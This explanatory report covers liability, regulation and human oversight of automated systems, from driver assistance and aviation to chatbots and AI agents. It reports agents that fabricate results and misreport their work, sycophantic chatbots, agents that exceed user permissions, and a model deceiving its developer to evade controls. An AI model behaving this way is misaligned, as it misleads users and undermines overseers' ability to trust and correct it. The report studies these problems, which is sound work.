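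Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to some misuse, including behaviour caused by a lack of concentration. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A carmaker would therefore find it harder to defend a weak monitoring system by pointing to a warning in the manual.

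Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm in question. A provider that ignores the AI Act's oversight duties may therefore have a harder time defending itself in a compensation case.

The directive also divides losses differently from how the Florida court did. The table assumes that a driver is 67% at fault and a defect accounts for the other 33%.

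| Who is hurt | What the company pays in the US | What the company pays under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | 33% of the loss in Florida, plus any punitive damages | The whole loss, though it may be able to recover part from the driver |
| The driver | Nothing in most states | A reduced share, possibly nothing |

The second row matters because, as Marquette Law School points out, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves.

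These rules affect how much a company will spend on a better interface. Let *H* be the value of the harm that a redesign would prevent, *C* its cost, and *s* the share of the harm that the company would otherwise have to pay for. Liability alone makes the redesign worthwhile for the company only if

*s* · *H* > *C*

Suppose a redesign would prevent $100 million of harm, a fifth of it to bystanders and the rest to drivers who are mostly at fault. With the Florida split, the company would save 33% of $20 million, or $6.6 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on the redesign. Under the EU directive, it could save up to $20 million on bystanders alone, since few drivers could repay it much of that amount. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out punitive damages, recalls and lost sales, but it illustrates how a company might underinvest in protecting inattentive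 drivers from their own mistakes.

The Chamber of Commerce's worry about innovation applies here too, since a company liable for all the damages might withdraw a useful system. The directive offers some protection. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given what was known at the time, although member states may limit this defence. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company can improve its interface without admitting fault. The company also owes nothing if a driver floors the accelerator in a car that has no defect.

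### Regulating the person and the machine together

Compensation comes only after someone has been hurt. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price propose acting earlier. They argue that lawmakers often respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person, without checking whether that person can make up for those weaknesses.

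Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several purposes a human in the loop might serve: correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down, or being someone to hold accountable. A person who corrects errors needs time and information, while one who is there only to be accountable may need neither and is likely to become a moral crumple zone. They want lawmakers to decide which role they intend, make sure the person can perform it, and regulate the person and the machine as one system.

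In Tempe, the safety driver's job was to correct errors. A regulator following this approach could have required Uber either to show that one person could stay alert for a full shift or to keep two people in the car. Such a rule makes a company pay for a workable interface before anyone is hurt. It can also protect people who would never sue, such as benefit claimants who do not know that a program influenced their case. But regulators must understand each kind of work well enough to recognise an unrealistic role, whereas liability does not depend on a regulator foreseeing the problem. Companies may also treat the rule as paperwork.

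The two approaches could support each other. A law could let a company pass responsibility to the operator only if the company had shown, in tests with ordinary users, that they can respond as it expects. If a carmaker's takeover request confused a third of drivers in those tests, the carmaker would remain liable when a driver failed to respond.

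## Chatbots and AI agents, where the user is also the overseer

A carmaker can state exactly how it expects drivers to respond to a takeover request and test whether they do. Companies that offer chatbots give users much vaguer guidance, warning that the system can make mistakes and recommending that they check important information. AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks in many steps, also stop to ask for the user's approval as they work. In both cases, the person who wants the work done also has to oversee the system, usually without training.

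### Failures that an autopilot rarely has

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks a chatbot whether to open a second branch, then has an agent draw up a budget and email it to her bank.

The chatbot's answer may run to two pages, and many different answers could be reasonable, so the owner has no single correct answer to check it against. Even if she avoids automation bias and weighs all the evidence she has, she may still not know whether the advice is good. Disagreement about what counts as an error also makes it hard to calculate how many errors a reviewer catches.

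The answer may also contain a fluent error, a false statement in confident, well-written prose. A faulty instrument often gives an implausible reading, like the 60 knots on Air France 447, but an invented figure for local rents looks just like a real one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The same prose from a human consultant might also mislead them, so this is not just automation bias.

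Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes praising users, agreeing with them and favouring arguments for what they already want to do. It shifts the machine's answer towards the person's judgement, which is the reverse of automation bias. If the owner already wants a second shop and the chatbot agrees, nothing in its answer prompts her to reconsider. Comparing her opinion before and after the advice would show no change, although she might now be more confident in a mistake. These three failures differ from mode confusion because they can occur even when she knows which of the chatbot's functions are active.

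A chatbot's behaviour can also change when its provider updates the model. The owner may have learned that it is good at arithmetic and bad at local law, and keep assuming this after an update has made it untrue. Her mistake resembles mode confusion, since she is wrong about how the system will behave. But an autothrottle has only a few modes and a display can name the current one, whereas nobody can list everything that an update changes in a language model. Her mistake also isn't automation bias if she has seen no evidence of the change.

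An agent can also report its own work inaccurately. It might tell the owner that it took the figures from her accounts when it made them up because it could not open the file. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they could not reach, or fabricating files. The owner knows what she asked the agent to do, so she is not confused about its mode. If the report is all she sees, she has not ignored contrary evidence either.

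### What flattery does to people

In controlled experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants had more confidence in the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model and were more willing to use it again (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Talking to it also made them less willing to repair a past conflict with another person than talking to a model that challenged them did. Neither personality nor experience with AI significantly changed the effects on trust.

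People can recognise heavy flattery, but they do not always distrust it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less flattering ones. They trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more if it seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement, the behaviour most likely to leave a mistake uncorrected, was almost unrelated to trust (−0.01 and 0.02).

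It is less clear that flattery leads to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one told to be more sycophantic.

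The ordinary chatbot flattered people, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. But it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would drive people further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

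The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points. It brought people together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot had a smaller effect on people who use AI less than once a week, since they have had less practice at discounting flattery.

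The two sets of experiments also seem to conflict on what users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings can be true if people like some validation but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

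The experiments used short, mostly impersonal tasks, though. When someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot, it has only that person's account, so it may have few facts to offer that the person has overlooked. Neither set followed people through months of conversation with a chatbot they treated as a friend. The results so far support concern about misplaced trust, but they do not show that ordinary chatbots generally push people to extremes.

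### Rules on how chatbots present themselves

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. The law firm Sidley notes an exception where this is already obvious. The guidelines, which are not binding, also cover how AI agents identify themselves, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add them, according to the law firm CMS.

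The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates a narrower group of products, companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service.

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that they require more than notices. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

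| | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main exclusions | Systems that are obviously AI | Customer service, work tools, simple voice assistants | Customer service, work assistants, education |
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Required | Required if a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | Required, with a prominent reminder if the user shows signs of dependence |
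| Regular reminders | None | At least every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Every two hours of continuous use, for everyone, to watch the time |
| Flattery | Not covered | Not covered | No excessive catering to users that causes dependence and damages their real relationships |
| New assessment after a major change | Not required | Not required | Required |
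| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover | People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service |

The figure for EU fines comes from Komsitsky (2026). China's highest fine is only about $30,000 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), so a large company probably has more to fear from an order to stop. App stores must also check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

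California has since gone further for children with a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An analysis for the California Legislature, written before the final amendments, describes usage reminders and time limits that only a parent can change. Unlike a reminder, a limit that ends the session does not depend on the child choosing to stop.

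### Whether notices and reminders work

A notice that a chatbot is an AI can correct the belief that it is a person. The European Commission hopes that the notice will also help people calibrate their trust. This is more doubtful, because a user who knows that a chatbot is an AI still cannot tell which of its statements are false or which of its compliments are undeserved. In the Pakistani trial, the physicians who followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice knew that it came from an AI.

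The evidence about reminders is indirect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research on other kinds of notice, which found that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent requests without much thought. How well a warning works also depends strongly on its design. If a reminder looks the same every two hours, users could come to dismiss it as easily as they dismiss a cookie banner.

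But a reminder to take a break has a different purpose from a consent request, and it might work for someone who has lost track of time. A provider could find out by showing reminders to a random half of its adult users, where the law does not already require them for everyone. It could compare how long the two groups stay, how often they come back, and how lonely they feel after a few months. None of the three sets of rules requires such a test. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but that number does not show whether anyone got help.

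Regulators could measure flattery more directly. Using Conlon and Schwardmann's method, a regulator could send a chatbot pairs of messages that describe the same decision but lean in opposite directions, and count the arguments on each side of the replies. Once someone has written the messages, the test needs no users, so the regulator could repeat it cheaply after each update. Providers will need some such measure to know what China's ban on "excessive" catering to users prohibits, although counting arguments would not show whether a user had become dependent.

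### How agents ask for permission

An agent runs inside software that controls which actions it may take without the user's approval. When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, such as deleting a file, the software pauses the agent and shows the user a request. If the user approves, the agent continues, and if not, it usually tries another approach. This puts a human in the loop, at level 5 of the ten-level scale.

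Many products also offer broader choices. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on these requests, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve one action or give wider permission for a session or longer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let the user change an action's details or add information before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

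Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Unlike a complacent operator, who checks the machine less often, someone with approval fatigue still answers every request but reads less and less of each, so the log still shows a human decision for every action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this decline can go unnoticed for a long time before it leads to a visible failure.

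The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative. A request might, for example, show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files. The two problems are connected, since people have little reason to keep reading requests they cannot understand.

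Agents sometimes exceed the permissions users give them, so an approval step does not guarantee that the user controls everything an agent does.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

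People could approve 97% of requests and still be reading them, since a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that share if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, which is more telling. They may have rejected many of those because they wanted something different, not because the plan was dangerous, but they evidently considered them.

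To measure what people miss, Anthropic used an outside firm to recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

The testers rejected the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. If a person had also reviewed every command, the share caught would therefore have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

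Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with files they cared about. Anthropic also does not say how often the check blocks harmless commands in this test, which a full comparison with human reviewers would require. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain a gap as large as that between 14% and 89%.

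Data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. People who choose manual approval may do different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

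### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than too many requests, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people have to supervise agents while the agents are working, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and someone who reads only the final output will miss errors along the way. This supervision takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill at the task to recognise a mistake. In their view, long use of AI erodes all three, and current products do little to prevent it.

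They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of human approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage later users to check them even less carefully.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, as one would expect if repeated approvals wear down attention. There is less evidence that people lose skills permanently, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise an agent. They present the feedback loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

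One of the three alternative views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot's advice narrowed the gap between opposed choices more among people who use AI at least weekly, which gives the adaptation view some support, but only for chatbots. People seem to adapt to agents partly by giving up on review. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

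Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem, and they propose several such tools themselves. But they point out that an explanation takes attention to read and can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Better tools also can't make up for an employer who expects someone to review requests for eight hours without a break.

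The last alternative is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to align AI systems, meaning to make them reliably act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this is possible, and that training on users' preferences is unreliable if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. That is a good reply to the claim about all oversight, but Anthropic's results fit a narrower claim, that automated checks can replace people for routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues would use such checks only to supplement human review, and only for matters that need no judgement. Deciding whether an action is risky takes judgement, yet Anthropic's check did it much better than the testers.

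### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a developer's agent asks for approval 200 times a day. If she spends ten seconds on each request, they take

200 × 10 = 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes

At two minutes each, which might be enough to open a file and work out what a command would do to it, they take 6.7 hours.

| Time per request | Time for 200 requests | Requests that fit into 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
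| 10 seconds | 33 minutes | 180 |
| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 60 |
| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 15 |

A developer who spent two minutes on each of 200 requests would have almost no time left for her own work. If she can spare half an hour, she can review 15 properly, and something else has to decide on the other 185.

Whether this is safer depends on how well a filter chooses the 15. Let *q* be the share of dangerous actions that she catches when she looks quickly at all 200 requests, and *c* the share she catches when she reviews a few carefully. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions that the filter passes to her. If everything else goes ahead without review, fewer requests are safer only if

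*r* · *c* > *q*

Suppose *q* is 14%, close to the rate in Anthropic's test, and *c* is 60%, an invented figure. The filter then has to pass on at least 23% of the dangerous actions to do as well as asking about everything. Even a filter that passes on only half of them would more than double the share the user catches, to 30%. But if an agent makes only a few requests a day and the user already catches 90% of the dangerous ones, a filter could easily lower that share.

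*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing a system that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. By the three-hundredth request, the person is likely to approve a malicious action without reading it. It is therefore safest to request approval for only some actions.

### What a regulator could require and test

Better-chosen requests are already becoming common. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. A regulator could require providers to test the filter that selects these actions by giving it a mix of known dangerous actions and ordinary ones. The results should include the share of dangerous actions the filter blocks or sends to a reviewer and the share of harmless actions it stops. Because this test needs no human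 participants, a provider could run it on thousands of actions and repeat it after every update, which would be impractical for a test with users.

Such a test would miss some dangers that depend on context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Sharing a folder with a supplier looks harmless unless one knows that the agent put the customer list in it an hour earlier. The test therefore has to include whole tasks as well as single commands.

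Less depends on the user's approval when an agent's actions can be undone. An agent could move files to a recovery folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft. The user could then undo a mistake instead of having to foresee it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible ones could need a stronger warning or a second confirmation. A regulator could test reversibility without relying on anyone's attention, by letting the agent act on a copy of a system, undoing the action, and checking that everything is as it was.

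Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, cannot be made reversible. Others can be undone only if someone notices in time. If the bicycle shop's agent sends the bank an invented budget, the owner can send a correction, but the bank may already have refused the loan. A person or a reliable automated check still has to approve such actions before the agent takes them.

When a person does decide, a summary designed for review can help. Instead of a command, the user could see that the agent will delete 312 photos and that no backup exists. The software should take these facts from its own records or from a trial run, because the agent's account of its work may be wrong. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish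 a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes at once, which makes it easier to see how they fit together.

Summaries have to be tested with people. A provider could plant dangerous actions in realistic sessions and compare how many of them users catch with the old and new summary designs. Fifteen users would probably be enough to reveal a confusing label, but not to show that people rarely miss a danger. Some of the dangerous actions should come late in a long session, because a summary that works early on may not work after the fiftieth request.

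Employers can go further than providers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and assigning approval to someone who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved. Someone who uses an agent alone, as the shop owner does, cannot take that last measure. They also suggest planting errors in ordinary work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. But they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results to judge employees' performance.

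A limit on the number of requests would be the easiest of these measures to write into law and to check, because the software can count them, but also the easiest to satisfy badly. An agent that reaches its limit of 15 could stop work until the next day, which would annoy users, or carry on without asking, which would defeat the purpose. A provider could also meet the limit by having its agent ask about almost nothing. The limit would therefore need a list of actions that always require approval, such as payments above a certain amount, and a rule that the agent must wait if the user has no time to review them.

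A more flexible rule would require providers to publish how many approval requests a typical user receives in a day and how long people in tests need to judge one properly. If multiplying the two gives 6.7 hours of review a day, the provider cannot reasonably count on users' approval as a safeguard.

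## Which of aviation's conditions hold for AI

Counting an agent's approval requests, and planting dangerous ones in test sessions, would ask of AI companies roughly what aviation regulators ask of cockpit designers. Many proposals for AI borrow from aviation like this, because airliners are both heavily automated and very safe. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. Aviation became safe while it automated.
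2. Regulating pilots and machines together helped cause this.
3. People use AI in conditions that resemble aviation's in the ways that matter.
4. So similar regulation will work for AI.

### Where aviation's safety came from

Over the past century, flying has become much safer while pilots have handed most of the work to machines. Ouyang reports in *Stratospheric safety standards* that aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, its worst year, equivalent to about 7,000 a year today. By 2022, a passenger could expect to fly every day for about 25,000 years before dying in a crash. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) dates the first autopilot to 1912 and notes that pilots now fly by hand only briefly.

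It is much harder to show what caused the improvement. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. Radar and satellite navigation show crews where they are, and other devices warn them of high ground and nearby aircraft. Training also changed, both in how crews handle machines and in how they communicate. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which a junior crew's reluctance to challenge the captain played a part. Airlines later taught crews to speak up.

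The FAA adopted its main rule on cockpit interfaces in 2013, when flying was already very safe, so that rule explains little of the improvement in safety. Broader regulation of pilots and aircraft began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licences and inspections. This regulation may explain much more of the improvement, but so many other things changed alongside it that nobody can cleanly separate its effect.

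Even a modest share could matter a great deal, though. Suppose the accident rate fell to a hundredth of its old level because better engines divided it by 4, better navigation by 5, and rules for pilots and cockpits by 5:

4 × 5 × 5 = 100

Without the rules, the rate would have fallen by 95% instead of 99%, leaving five times as many accidents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what AI regulators can reasonably hope for. If rules on how people and machines work together cut aviation's accidents to a fifth, copying them might do the same for AI, but it would not bring the hundredfold improvement that people associate with flying.

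### Six conditions compared

The comparison between AI and aviation is strongest for the people using the systems. According to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, AI users now face the problems pilots had with staying vigilant, taking over suddenly, keeping their skills and trusting the system too much. The machines themselves are less alike, since today's AI is more changeable than an autopilot and acts more independently.

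Aviation regulators also work under conditions that are rare elsewhere.

| Condition | Airlines | Partly automated cars | Medical AI | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operators | Licensed and regularly retested | One driving test, with nothing on the system | Trained in medicine, less often in the AI | Anyone | Anyone, from engineers to beginners |
| Few manufacturers | Two make most large airliners | Dozens | Hundreds | A few leading developers, but many products built on their models | The same, and users add their own tools |
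| Fixed, certified configurations | Yes | Approved in Europe, self-certified in the US, and often updated | Mostly, with some changes approved in advance | No | No, and each user's set-up differs |
| Defined tasks | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Visible accidents | Yes | Yes, but the automation's part may be hidden | Often mistaken for the illness | Rarely | Sometimes, as when files disappear |
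| Shared interest in safety | Strong, since a crash kills the crew and frightens every airline's customers | Partial, since convenience sells cars | Strong in principle, but staff fear punishment | Weak where users enjoy flattery | Mixed, since users want speed and others may bear the harm |

Regulators created some of aviation's conditions, so they may be able to create some that AI lacks. In the early 1920s, Americans could carry passengers without a federal licence, in aircraft that no federal inspector had seen. A regulator could require training for employees who oversee AI agents, make a hospital's supplier keep one version of a model in place until the next has been tested, or require software to log what an agent did. But it cannot easily give a chatbot a defined task, since people use chatbots because they will answer almost anything, and no rule would make the harm from a year of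 bad advice as obvious as a plane crash.

Which conditions matter depends on which of aviation's methods a regulator wants to copy. Certifying an interface requires a stable product and a list of tasks to test. Licensing requires a limited group of operators, so it would be impractical for the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Investigating failures requires none of these conditions, but someone must notice the failure and the records must survive. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who draw on nuclear and aviation safety rules are quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. That optimism seems justified for cars and single-purpose medical devices, but for chatbots it seems more justified for investigating failures than for certification.

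### How aviation learns from failures

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

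The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, although this immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as a model for encouraging people to report.

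Other reports are compulsory. Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, even if nobody is hurt. These incidents include losing the information on more than half of the cockpit displays, so the requirement covers at least one kind of interface failure.

The NTSB then investigates independently of the FAA, whose own rules may have contributed to the accident. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to concentrate on causes instead of fault. Ouyang notes that Congress took decades to separate investigation from enforcement in this way.

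Some of this would transfer well to hospitals, where staff often hide mistakes for fear of losing their licences. The researchers whose work Ouyang describes propose limited immunity for clinicians who report unsafe AI, and an independent body to audit systems that malfunction. Immunity is less useful for ordinary chatbot users, who have no licence to lose, than for companies and their employees, who do have something to lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could reassure companies that fear for their reputations, but warns that attackers might flood such a system with false reports.

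### Crash reports for partly automated cars

US crash reporting for driver-assistance systems is compulsory, as in aviation, but it has little else of aviation's arrangement. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers to report a crash within five days of learning of it if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Late or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

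A manufacturer may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

NHTSA still sees the full reports and can use them to look for defects, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking its work. The narrative may include whether the car warned the driver. Researchers would need the version to compare crashes before and after a software update, such as Tesla's 2023 recall, and the third item to tell whether drivers were using the system where it was not meant to work.

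Electrek has tried to identify the crashes in redacted reports by matching their times and places to local news. By October 2026 it had linked nine fatal crashes to reports that driver assistance was engaged, which earlier public accounts had not mentioned. In Moraine, Ohio, where a motorcyclist died, the press had not identified the car as a Tesla. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. These matches show that the system was on, but not that it caused the crash. Electrek also openly campaigns against the redactions.

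Tesla argues that disclosure would help its competitors. In April 2026 a federal judge largely agreed, in a case brought by The Washington Post. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the court held that the narratives and version data were exempt because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but it was not convinced that releasing the data on operating conditions would.

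The ruling settles what public-records law allows but leaves open whether the policy is wise. Other manufacturers publish their narratives and stay in business. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes how Tesla itself released the narratives of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported, most of which were not the automation's fault. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential. NHTSA could also protect real trade secrets by publishing a few standard facts instead of the narratives, such as when the car last warned the driver and whether the driver braked.

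Reports can also arrive late or not at all. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports filed months after the crashes (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). Because companies have to report a crash only once they learn of it, a company that collects less crash data has less to report. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to receive such data to be required to look for crashes, which would have covered Ford's delay in learning of the BlueCruise deaths.

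Full disclosure of crashes would still leave out every case in which the driver prevented one. A hundred crashes could mean that the automation made 1,000 dangerous mistakes and drivers missed 10% of them, or that it made 10,000 and they missed 1%. The manufacturer should probably improve driver monitoring in the first case and the automation in the second. A regulator needs data on near misses to tell which is true. Cars could record these automatically, for example by logging each time a driver braked hard or steered sharply while the system was on, although some of those drivers would be reacting when the system had made no mistake.

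### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

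| | US aviation | US driver assistance | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Immediate | 5 days | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Near misses | Some compulsory, others voluntary and confidential | Not covered | Not covered |
| Main investigator | The NTSB | NHTSA, if it opens an inquiry | The provider |

The European duty is broader than the American one because it covers fundamental rights. If the benefits office's fraud program discriminated against immigrants, the provider might have to report it even if nobody was physically hurt. But if a careful case worker caught every wrong score, there would be no harm to report, and other offices with less careful staff might never hear of the fault.

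After reporting, the provider must investigate its own system. Article 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires it to cooperate with the authorities and to tell them before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A provider knows its software best, but it has a reason to blame the user. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument for bringing the Act closer to aviation by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators.

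According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, providers of AI in medical devices use this procedure only to report breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. Latham & Watkins notes that draft European Commission guidance would apply the same limit to other sectors with equivalent rules. This avoids duplicate reports, but it could scatter evidence about one model among several authorities.

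California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers some events before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law is aimed at disasters and does not cover ordinary misunderstandings between a person and a chatbot.

### What a chatbot's provider could report

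A useful definition of a reportable interaction failure would need to exclude ordinary software faults, such as a server outage, and deliberate misuse, such as tricking a chatbot into writing a threat. One possibility is to define it as a serious harm, or a near miss, to which both the system's output and a predictable human response contributed. This would cover cases where a patient takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot invented it and cited a real journal, or where a user approves the deletion of a company's records because the request showed only an obscure command.

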